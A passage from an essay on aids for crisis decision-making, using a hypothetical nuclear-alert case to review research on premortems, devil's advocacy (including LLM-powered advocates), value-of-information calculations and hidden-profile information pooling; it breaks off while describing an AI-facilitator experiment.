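4. People take turns reading out one reason each until all the lists are empty, while a facilitator records them.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are starting to appear.

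Klein's method makes criticism the assigned task, so a person who finds a flaw is doing the job rather than being disloyal. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, including McDermott, who had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military project to build algorithms for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then wrote that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

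The method also treats failure as certain, which changes what people look for. According to the handout, people who worry about a plan ordinarily still assume that it will work, and this limits the flaws they notice. In the missile case, an adviser who asks "Could a higher alert level provoke them?" is likely to hear that it probably wouldn't. If the staff assumes that it did provoke them, it has to work out the sequence of events that followed, some of which it may be able to prevent.

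### What the experiments measured

In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Advocates often cite this figure to say that a premortem makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems, and Klein described the result as a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But, as Collins points out, the paper did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would have listed ten reasons lists thirteen, and the extra three may be trivial or wrong, so the result does not show that people foresee problems better.

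Even the increase in the number of reasons depends on what the premortem is compared with. In two experiments for a master's thesis, people did either a premortem or a worst-case exercise. Among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods. In the other experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons.

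There is better evidence that a premortem lowers confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That recovery is reasonable if the solutions are good, but a weak solution could also reassure a leader.

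*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence in a study of 53 students. They considered a much smaller plan, a university's demand that everyone change their email password after a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

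*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a conference poster with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports the largest tests of the method and the least favorable results. Across four studies, 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were again less confident, especially compared with people who had imagined success. But they tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than anyone else to improve their results. These were individuals with personal goals, and luck does decide many basketball games. Still, a crisis staff could make the same mistake if it listed "the adversary was irrational" as the main cause of failure and considered the exercise finished.

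Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. The two student experiments on plans could not show whether the students were overconfident, because there was no outcome to compare their confidence with.

*How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation by Gallop that also led to a journal article, offers the best evidence that a premortem improves the plan itself. The experiment assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. An expert panel then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems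 from the historical case behind the scenario, a valuable measure because it checks their lists against real events. But the experiment had only about 20 teams, and brainstorming is a weak comparison for a task that calls for criticism.

Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out a plan afterwards. In that experiment, also done for the master's thesis, 52 Army cadets worked in teams through six timed field exercises. They used a premortem for three exercises and the standard military way of evaluating a plan for the other three. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or act. However, unlike an adversary, an obstacle on a training course doesn't react to the plan.

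None of this work shows that people who do a premortem choose a better option. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked the method, but he guessed that it would lead people to adjust a plan they were about to adopt and seldom to abandon it (quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem*, 2017). If he was right, the leader in the missile case would probably still raise the alert level, but more carefully.

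People who use premortems at work are more enthusiastic than the experiments justify. EFCOG's *The Use of Premortem Techniques*, a paper from a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, draws on almost eight years of use and reports that teams identified up to 60 risks in half a day, which is again a count of reasons. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, write that a panel reviewing US military concepts between 2002 and 2007 learned something new from every premortem across a couple of dozen reviews. The reviews had no comparison group, and people may find a method useful even if it doesn't work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced reliance on bad output the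 most, but users thought "what if" questions were more helpful.

### A machine-assisted premortem

Software could run most of Klein's procedure for a crisis staff. It would first give everyone the same short statement of the plan and its failure, such as "We raised the alert level on Monday. It is Thursday, and the crisis is much worse." Each person would then privately type reasons for the failure. In Klein's version people write alone but read their reasons aloud, so a junior officer still has to tell the leader that the plan provoked a war. A program can remove the names and reword the entries so that nobody recognises a colleague's style.

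The program would next group reasons that describe the same cause. A list of 60 risks is too long for a leader, and such lists get worse as they grow. *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant* (Westergård, 2025) describes a language-model assistant built for organisations whose risk lists had filled up with duplicates while missing relevant risks. When grouping causes, however, a program that ranks them by how many people named them will bury any that only one specialist knew about, such as the laptop problem in Klein's example. Causes that only one person named therefore need a separate place on the screen.

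The program should wait until the staff have finished listing causes of failure, then add any that nobody named and label them as its own. If its list came first, people would probably elaborate on it and stop searching for other causes.

Recent experiments suggest that asking a language model once for the ways in which the plan could fail is a poor way to get these additions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had the models produce many separate forecasts of the same event and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The test covered 59 basketball games and 15 events from a public forecasting site. The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. In the basketball test, the model naming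 the questions had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts drew on, so missing information cannot explain the result. Identifying the questions from a single forecast worked better but still missed many of them.

A premortem program could have its model write perhaps 20 separate accounts of how the plan failed, compare them in pairs and show the staff where they differ. These differences would reflect variation in the model's reasoning, and the outcome of the real crisis could depend on something that none of the accounts mentions.

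Going through the plan one step at a time may also help. *SIMMER* (2026) is a benchmark that uses a simulator to check plans written by language models. In its tests, asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise and revise their own plans cut failures by over 40%. Having them simulate the consequences of each action cut immediate failures by 73% to 80% and delayed ones by 69% to 72%. Unlike a foreign government, though, the simulator follows fixed rules. In the missile case, the equivalent would be to list each order that a higher alert level triggers and ask what the adversary would see by satellite as a result.

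Adding the word "premortem" to a prompt seems to achieve little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The premortem prompt lowered the score by 0.008, which could easily be due to chance. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning raised it by 0.03, which is one more reason to leave that arithmetic to ordinary software. Newer models may respond differently. The result also may not apply to a crisis staff, which would use a premortem to improve its own plan rather than a model's forecasts.

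Finally, the program turns the main causes of failure into warning signs. Klein thinks a premortem makes a team more alert to early trouble. A program can make the signs of trouble explicit by recording, for each cause, an observable event, the source that would report it and the time by which it should appear. It can then check incoming reports against this list every hour, whereas Klein's teams reread theirs every few months.

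All of this creates a record, which is a drawback in government. Miller and Rosenblum ran their premortems quietly in a trusted group and wrote nothing down. They feared that internal opponents would use the list of flaws to kill a plan, or that the list would leak to the press or Congress. In a war, the adversary's intelligence service would also want to read it. The staff could keep the warning signs, which it needs, and delete the rest.

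### The missile case, 72 hours later

Suppose the leader has raised the alert level and three days later the crisis is worse. A staff might suggest these causes. The last column corresponds to Klein's fifth step.

| What went wrong | Warning sign | Change to make now |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary took the alert as preparation for a strike and got ready to launch first | Warheads join the launchers, or launchers leave cover for firing positions | Tell the adversary what the alert covers before it begins |
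| Conventional air strikes continued and happened to destroy nuclear launchers, so the adversary thought a disarming attack had begun | Tomorrow's target list includes sites near the launchers' hiding places | Remove those targets |
| The adversary didn't notice the alert, and the leader took a more dangerous step to get a reaction | After 24 hours the adversary's messages are unchanged, and the staff is drafting a second step | Decide in advance how to treat silence |
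| The alert took tanker aircraft away from the conventional war, and the front began to collapse | Commanders ask for the aircraft back | Leave those aircraft out of the alert |
| An ally learned of the alert from the news and closed its bases | The ally's officials delay flight permissions | Call the ally first |

Four of the five causes are largely within the government's control. Gandhi's results suggest people would not write such a list unprompted, so the program should ask everyone for at least one cause that is their own side's fault.

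A useful warning sign has to be diagnostic, like evidence about the adversary's motives. Launchers staying away from their bases are a poor sign, because they would stay away whether the alert had frightened the adversary or deterred it. Warheads joining the launchers would show that the danger had grown, but not that the alert was the cause, because the same thing would happen if the adversary had meant to strike all along. This sign also comes very late. The target list is a much better sign, because the staff can read it before any aircraft take off.

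The staff should then do the same exercise for leaving the alert level alone. This is harder, because doing nothing doesn't look like a plan. Someone has to write it out as one: keep the current alert level, watch the launchers and continue the conventional war for 72 hours. Now it is Thursday again, and the crisis is worse for different reasons:

- The adversary really was preparing a first strike, and it caught bombers on their runways and submarines in port. The warning sign would be its own submarines putting to sea in unusual numbers.
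- The adversary took the lack of a response as weakness and issued an ultimatum. Before that, its diplomats would probably have begun to mention the missiles in their demands.
- A newspaper published satellite images of the empty bases, and public pressure pushed the leader into a larger and more hurried alert on the third day. Reporters' questions would give some notice of this.
- Nervous commanders took precautions on their own authority, and the adversary detected what looked like a secret alert. Cancelled leave and unusual fuel requests would show up first in the government's own records.

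Doing both exercises keeps the objections from all falling on one option, but it does not establish which option is better. One list may be longer only because people searched harder, and a vivid story can make its outcome seem more likely than it is. The staff should also look for causes that would ruin either choice. For instance, if the adversary had already decided to strike on Wednesday, the crisis could be worse by Thursday at either alert level. Such a cause counts against an option only to the extent that the option makes the damage worse.

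## Arguing against the favoured option

A premortem has the whole staff criticise a plan. Devil's advocacy, an older method, assigns one person or program to argue against a position regardless of the critic's own view. The name comes from the official who once argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. Leaders can also hear an opposing case through dialectical inquiry, red teaming or multiple advocacy. These three methods and devil's advocacy differ in who argues, what they argue for, and whether they believe it.

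| Method | Who argues | What they argue for | Do they believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | An assigned critic | Rejecting or changing the favoured plan | Often not |
| Dialectical inquiry | Two halves of one group | Two opposed plans, each in full | Often not, at least in one half |
| Red teaming | A separate team | The adversary's side, or ways to defeat the plan | Usually not, since they are playing a part |
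| Multiple advocacy | Advisers who already disagree | The policy that each of them wants | Yes |

In dialectical inquiry, half of the group writes down a plan and the assumptions behind it. The other half reverses those assumptions and builds a plan on the reversed ones. The halves then debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep. In the missile case, one half would assume the launchers left in order to fire and would argue for raising the alert level. The other would assume they left in order to hide and would argue for keeping the alert level where it is and telling the adversary so.

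Cosier, a management researcher, points out that dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, needs an alternative plan, and suggests that criticism alone may bring the same benefits. The alternative plan is also a risk for an aid meant to challenge leaders, because making the case for a plan is close to recommending it. Making the case for both plans at equal length would reduce that risk.

A red team attacks a plan or reasons as the adversary would, as ChatGPT did when it played Russia in the George Mason wargame. Red team members usually argue a position they may not hold, but the members of Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet intentions for the CIA in 1976, largely believed what they argued.

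In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a way to organise a president's advisers that relies on disagreements they already have. An official whom George called the custodian keeps the debate fair by making sure the weaker side has enough information, staff and access to the president. The custodian does not push a policy of their own. If the defence minister wanted the alert and the foreign minister opposed it, the custodian would check that both had seen the same satellite images. The method takes time, and a wartime inner circle may not include advisers who disagree.

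### What assigned critics do to human groups

In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups used dialectical inquiry. Others used devil's advocacy, in which half of the members criticised a plan written by the other half, who revised it until everyone could accept it. The remaining groups worked by consensus, talking until they agreed. Both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

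In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations than their own members made on average. This suggests that argument makes better use of what each person can contribute.

Other experiments have also generally found that criticism helps. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people made better judgements when they heard a devil's advocate than when they didn't. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that much of this research compared the advocate with unchallenged expert advice.

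Researchers never settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (1984) called the earlier comparisons equivocal, and Schweiger and Finger, who wrote it, suspected that the order in which people saw the material had influenced some of the results. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry left their companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. The participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier findings.

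Two later experiments compared assigned critics with people who sincerely disagreed. In one of them, in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had participants hear a dissenting view either from a person who held it or from one of three devil's advocates. Participants knew that the first advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that the second privately disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the advocates. Even the advocate who believed the argument did worse, so part of the difference seems to come from labelling the critic a devil's advocate.

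Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey ran the other experiment in 2002 with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone had privately preferred the same option beforehand, while in others one person had preferred a different one. Half of the groups used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how strongly each group favoured further information that supported its choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

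An assigned critic can even harden the majority's view. Nemeth's group found that people who faced a devil's advocate generated more thoughts in support of the position they already held. One likely reason is that everyone knows the advocate would have attacked any plan, so the attack isn't evidence against this one. Another is that answering the attack makes people rehearse their own case. And if the advocate gives up politely, as someone with nothing at stake easily can, the plan may appear to have passed a test.

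After hearing a devil's advocate, the group may also feel that it has done its duty. James Thomson, a White House aide in the 1960s, said this happened with George Ball, the under secretary of state who opposed escalation in Vietnam. Ball's dissent was sincere, but according to Thomson his colleagues treated it as a role and encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They listened to him from time to time, felt that they had given the other side a full hearing, and carried on. The CIA tried to make the role an institution, also without lasting success.

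The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Schweiger and his colleagues compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared an assigned critic with a real dissenter, so an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a real dissenter. Schweiger's 1986 experiment also required the group to revise its plan until the critics could accept it, whereas a group that only has to listen can return to its original plan. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement fades quickly once the conflict becomes intense.

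This suggests that a crisis staff should first find out who actually disagrees, preferably by asking each adviser to write down a view before the leader speaks. The staff should assign a critic only if nobody does.

### How a language model plays the part

Two research teams have described their programs in enough detail to show how this works. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built one for groups that receive advice from a machine. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed one for groups in which a junior member faces several senior ones. Both programs go through roughly four steps:

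1. Detect the emerging preference. Chiang's program has an easy job, because each member records a prediction before the discussion. Lee's uses a separate "summary agent" to read the chat and state the majority view, since language models tend to lose track of points in the middle of a long conversation. A national leader is harder to read. "How long would the bombers take to disperse?" may reveal a preference or may only be a question, and some leaders hide their preference to get candid advice. The program should therefore show the preference it has inferred and let the leader correct it.
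2. Choose a target. The program can attack the majority's view or, if the group also has a recommendation engine, the engine's advice.
3. Draft the objection. Chiang's program writes criticisms of under 20 words in one version and conversational replies in another. Lee's first acknowledges the other person's view and then asks a gentle question. The devil's advocate prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), one of three kinds of intervention in that experiment, tells the model to pick a rival to the consensus and argue only from factual differences. Lee's program also compares each draft with its earlier messages, so that it doesn't repeat itself.
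4. Deliver it. Lee's program speaks after about eight human messages. Chiang's interactive version sorts every message into analysis, a question to a colleague, or neither. If a message is analysis and agrees with the target, the program challenges its reasoning. These checks take time, and the group has sometimes moved on before the reply appears.

### What happened to decisions

Chiang and colleagues tested their advocate on 350 people in 120 small online groups, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a program's recommendation, discussed the case with the others and gave a final answer. The majority's answer counted as the group's decision. The researchers deliberately trained the program on a biased sample. It was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few earlier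 offences.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the group's initial majority view or the program's recommendation. It either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

Groups in which the model joined the discussion and argued against the recommendation were more accurate than groups with no such advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. Arguing against the majority's view had no detectable effect.

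This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of a dozen comparisons with the groups that had no advocate. A direct comparison favoured attacking the machine's advice over attacking the majority, but the difference narrowly missed significance. Only 17 groups had an interactive advocate that attacked the majority, compared with 28 that had one attacking the machine, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that the recommending program had seen in training. The main reason to have an advocate is to stop groups from following wrong recommendations, and it did not do so reliably.

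Still, the target could plausibly matter, because people can join in criticising a machine without admitting a mistake or taking sides against a colleague. Chiang and colleagues suspect that attacks on the majority hurt people's confidence and soured the mood, and note that discussions with the interactive advocate were shorter when it attacked the majority. If a crisis staff used a model such as the one Peters proposes, a second program could attack its 68% estimate with little embarrassment to anyone. Attacking the leader's own preference is harder, and it is the program's only task when no model is giving advice.

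The experiments on rank come closer to that situation. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, once with an AI advocate and once without. The instructions steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards bold ones. Seniors could also decide whether the junior received a bonus, which made disagreeing with them feel risky.

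*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 such groups. The juniors' safety scores with the ordinary advocate are identical in the two papers, including the standard deviation, so the later paper apparently includes the earlier paper's groups. The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

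The tasks had no right answer, so these experiments cannot show whether an advocate improves decisions. About 80% of the decisions in the larger study matched the seniors' preference. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and another found the advocate useful at first but ignored it more as the discussion went on. A current model would write better objections than the older ones both teams used, but that won't help much if people ignore the advocate because it is an AI.

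### What happened to dissenters

Half of the 24 groups used the relay from *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which let the junior privately send an opinion to the program. The program reworded the opinion and posted it as its own. The seniors did not know the relay existed, and because the program also kept posting counterarguments it had written itself, they could not tell that anyone in the group disagreed. *Amplifying Minority Voices* describes the design but reports no experiment. The 2026 study tests whether the relay protects people.

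It didn't. These are the juniors' average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, with the amount they typed:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Each AI column covers only 12 juniors, but the drop in safety with the relay is large and statistically clear. The increase in typing is not statistically clear after the researchers correct for multiple comparisons.

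The interviews help explain the drop. The seniors ignored the program in both versions. With ordinary counterarguments, this did the junior no harm, and some juniors said the program made them feel less alone. With the relay, the junior watched colleagues ignore the junior's own argument and could not defend it without giving up anonymity. One junior called this "a little" intimidating.

The machine-assisted premortem also rewords what people write, but everyone contributes and knows that the entries come from colleagues, so the staff has less excuse to dismiss them. The relay hid both the author's name and the fact that the author was human. A program that passes on dissent in a crisis should label it as coming from a member of the staff.

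Even that label may not protect anyone in a small nuclear staff. If only one office knows where the air force will strike tomorrow, readers can tell who wrote an objection that mentions those targets.

### What happened to effort and satisfaction

In the 2025 experiment, the advocate's counterarguments raised average satisfaction with the process from 5.10 to 5.55 on the seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. People reported slightly more mental effort, but the difference could be due to chance. The relay was more work for juniors, who had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the program and wait up to eight messages for it to speak.

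Chiang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for satisfaction. The groups that argued with an interactive devil's advocate, which criticised the machine, were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. Compared with groups that had no advocate, they rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, against 4.4) and wrote about 200 more words per group. Some participants lost patience. When the program asked one group to look beyond a defendant's 19 earlier offences, a participant replied that there was "no time to rethink".

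The consensus groups in the 1986 study were also happier with their recommendations, even though those recommendations were worse. A government that chose between aids that challenge leaders by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the less effective one.

### Can a machine be an authentic dissenter?

Chiang and colleagues argue that a language model can offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any member of the group at risk. They are right about the risk. A human advocate who keeps objecting may lose friends or a promotion, and nobody faces that danger when a program raises the same point again an hour later.

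But that lack of risk also removes information. When a colonel tells a wartime leader that the alert is a mistake, the leader learns the colonel's reasons and also that someone who knows the subject thinks they are worth risking a career for. A program told to object supplies only the reasons, since it would have argued just as fluently against leaving the alert level alone. Some seniors in the 2026 experiment noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, and they trusted it less as a result. Chappidi and colleagues tested language models in different roles on clinical cases and also found that the assigned role can change what a model concludes, so a model's objection as a critic is a poor guide to how it would otherwise read the evidence.

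A program could recover some of the lost information. Before being given the leader's preference, a model could assess the main assumptions several times, including the assumption that the launchers left in order to fire. If most runs rated that assumption as doubtful, the screen could show that result and label any later objections as written on instruction. The program should also be able to report that it found no good objection, because people have more reason to take its objections seriously if it doesn't always raise them.

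I would not call even this authentic dissent, because every run of the model has the same training and probably the same blind spots, and still nobody has risked anything by giving the answer.

A staff officer who reads ten machine-written objections and finds nine of them weak may be convinced by the tenth, and can then put it to the leader sincerely and under their own name. One participant in the 2026 experiment asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Under this arrangement, the officer who adopted the argument would be responsible.

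### A weak objection and a strong one

Suppose that the launchers left six hours after an air strike on a depot near their base, and that satellites have seen no activity at the sites where the adversary stores its warheads. The leader wants to raise the alert level. A program might produce either of these objections:

- Weak: "Raising the alert level could appear escalatory and have unintended consequences. Has the team fully considered the alternatives?"
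- Strong: "The case for the alert assumes that the launchers left in order to fire. They left six hours after our aircraft hit a depot 20 kilometres away, and the warhead storage sites have been quiet since. If they are running from our air strikes, bombers dispersing tonight will look like the next stage of the attack. The alert would protect the bombers, but the submarines already at sea can retaliate without them. Activity at the storage sites would count against this objection."

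The weak objection would fit any alert in any crisis. The leader can reply that the team has considered the alternatives, and will probably feel more certain after saying so. The strong objection identifies the assumption behind the decision and provides facts that bear on it. It also includes what the adversary would see, the best reason for the alert, and what would prove the objection wrong.

Lee and colleagues also recommend specific objections over general ones, and suggest having the model look up supporting material. Accuracy matters more when objections are specific. The advocate in Chiang's study sometimes brought up information that was not in the case file, and participants mocked it. In a crisis, each fact in an objection should link to the report it came from, because one invented detail, such as a depot that does not exist, would discredit the rest of the objection.

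The strong objection can still be wrong. An adversary that fears losing its missiles to air strikes may decide to use them first, and the storage sites may show no activity because the warheads were already on the trucks. But a leader who answers this way has shifted the argument from the adversary's intentions to the location of the warheads, which the staff can try to establish.

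## Finding missing information and untested assumptions

A leader who asks where the warheads are may find that nobody on the staff knows. Other gaps are harder to notice, because someone has the answer and hasn't mentioned it, or because nobody has thought to ask. Each gap needs a different tool:

- Nobody on the leader's side has the fact. Finding out whether warheads have joined the launchers might take another satellite pass and several hours. A program can estimate whether the answer is worth the wait.
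- Someone in the room has the fact but hasn't said it. An air force officer may know that a strike hit a depot near the missile base six hours before the launchers left, and may assume that everyone else knows too. A program can prompt people for what only they know.
- Nobody has stated the assumption. The whole staff may take it for granted that the adversary stores its warheads away from its launchers. In a key assumptions check, a group writes down what has to be true for its judgement to hold and then tests each item.

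### Whether a missing fact is worth the wait

Anyone can object to any decision by saying "We need more intelligence," and sometimes the objection is only a way to delay. Staff can test it by estimating the *value of information*, which is the expected loss a leader avoids by learning a fact before deciding. They calculate an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. If the leader would make the same decision whatever the fact turned out to be, learning it has no value.

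In the missile case, the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule put the probability of a first strike at 0.09. Suppose the staff assigns a loss of 100 to leaving the alert level alone when a strike is in preparation, a loss of 10 to raising it needlessly, and 0 to the other outcomes. These losses are invented, and only their relative size matters. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Without more information, holding costs 0.09 × 100 = 9.0 in expectation and alerting costs 0.91 × 10 = 9.1. The two are almost tied, with holding slightly better.
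2. The staff can order a check on warhead movement. It reads positive with probability 0.9 if the adversary is preparing a strike and 0.1 if it isn't, so it will read positive about 17% of the time.
3. A positive reading raises the probability of a strike to 47%, and the leader should alert. A negative one lowers it to about 1%, and the leader should hold.
4. The check can still mislead. It misses a real strike with probability 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, which costs 0.9 in expectation. It gives a false alarm with probability 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091, which costs 0.91. Deciding after the check therefore costs 1.81.
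5. The best choice without the check costs 9.0, so the check is worth 9.0 − 1.81, or about 7.2 units. The leader should accept any delay that costs less than that.

The main risk of delay is that a strike may arrive before the check is finished. If that strike would do the full 100 units of damage, waiting for the check is still the best choice unless a strike in preparation is at least 89% likely to arrive before the result. The threshold is this high because, without the check, the leader's best choice was to hold anyway, which leaves the country just as exposed.

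The answer changes a great deal with the assumed losses:

| Loss if a strike finds the alert level unchanged | Loss from a needless alert | Hold now | Alert now | Decide after the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 45.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.0 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

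In the third row, a surprise strike would do so much harm that even a 1% chance of one justifies the alert. The leader would raise the alert level whatever the check showed, so there is no reason to wait for it. In the last row, the leader thinks a needless alert could start the war. Even after a positive result, a strike is slightly less likely than not, so this leader would not raise the alert level whatever the result. In the second row, the leader has little time. The best immediate choice is to raise the alert level, and waiting for the check is worse if a strike in preparation has more than about a 9% chance of arriving before the result.

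The same satellite pass can therefore justify a long wait or none at all, depending on losses that nobody can measure. A program should ask the leader or a senior adviser to estimate the losses, try a range of values and report where the answer changes. It should do the same with the reliability of the check, which is also a guess. If the trucks left with the warheads already on board, the satellites might detect no movement even before a strike. Lowering the chance of detecting a real strike from 0.9 to 0.5 halves the check's value in the first row.

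People who disagree about the adversary can still agree that the check is worth doing. In the earlier example, one adviser put the chance of a first strike at 33% and another put it at 2% because they had different priors. With the first row's losses, the first adviser would alert now and the second would hold, but both should want the check if it is quick, because it is worth 2.7 units to the first and 0.8 to the second.

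This calculation poses a problem for an aid meant to challenge leaders rather than recommend actions, because the program must work out which action is better without the check in order to value the check. If the screen shows "hold 9.0, alert 9.1", the aid has ranked the options by a difference of 0.1 in an invented unit. The aid could keep those figures off the main screen and show only what the check is worth and which result would change the decision. When there is no time for the calculation, staff can at least ask what answer would change the leader's mind and whether it could arrive in time.

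### Facts that someone in the room already has

A group can miss the right answer even when its members have all the facts between them. Psychologists study this with the *hidden profile*, a task whose right answer appears only if members share facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) used a simulated political caucus and argued that members mainly discuss facts they all already knew and facts that support what they already prefer.

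Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows how such a task works. All three members of a group know three points in favour of candidate B and one in favour of candidate A. Each member also knows a second point for A that the others don't. Everyone therefore sees three points for B and two for A, although the group has four for A between them. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information, groups chose A 83% of the time.

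A crisis staff could easily be in the same position. Suppose everyone knows that the adversary's leaders are in bunkers, its state television is threatening retaliation, and its forces are jamming radars near the border. Only the air force officer knows about the strike on the depot. An imagery analyst knows that the warhead storage sites are quiet, a naval officer knows that the submarines are in port, and a diplomat knows that the adversary's ambassador has asked whether the air strikes will spread to the missile bases. Each of these four people sees three signs of an attack and one sign of fear, but together they have four signs of fear and still only three of an attack. Some evidence matters more than other evidence, so nobody should decide by counting signs, but a leader who hears only the three shared facts will get a badly distorted picture.

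The quality of a group's decision seems to depend on how much its members discuss the facts they hold privately. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had three-person groups work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

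Advisers who know each other may be better at pooling information that only some of them hold. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when critical clues were spread among the members. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that a formal advocacy procedure brought out more information than unstructured discussion. But a group can hear a fair sample of the facts and still choose badly. The review *Information sampling in group decision making* treats this as a separate problem.

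### Two experiments with AI facilitators

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, by José Córdova and four colleagues, tested whether a language model could help groups make decisions. The experiment put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The best candidate had four exceptional ratings and each rival had three, but only one of the best candidate's four was visible to all three members. Before the discussion, each member's own information favored a different candidate.

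A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a model sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. It could do three things: summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had contributed little, or play devil's advocate. The system worked like this:

1. It looked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
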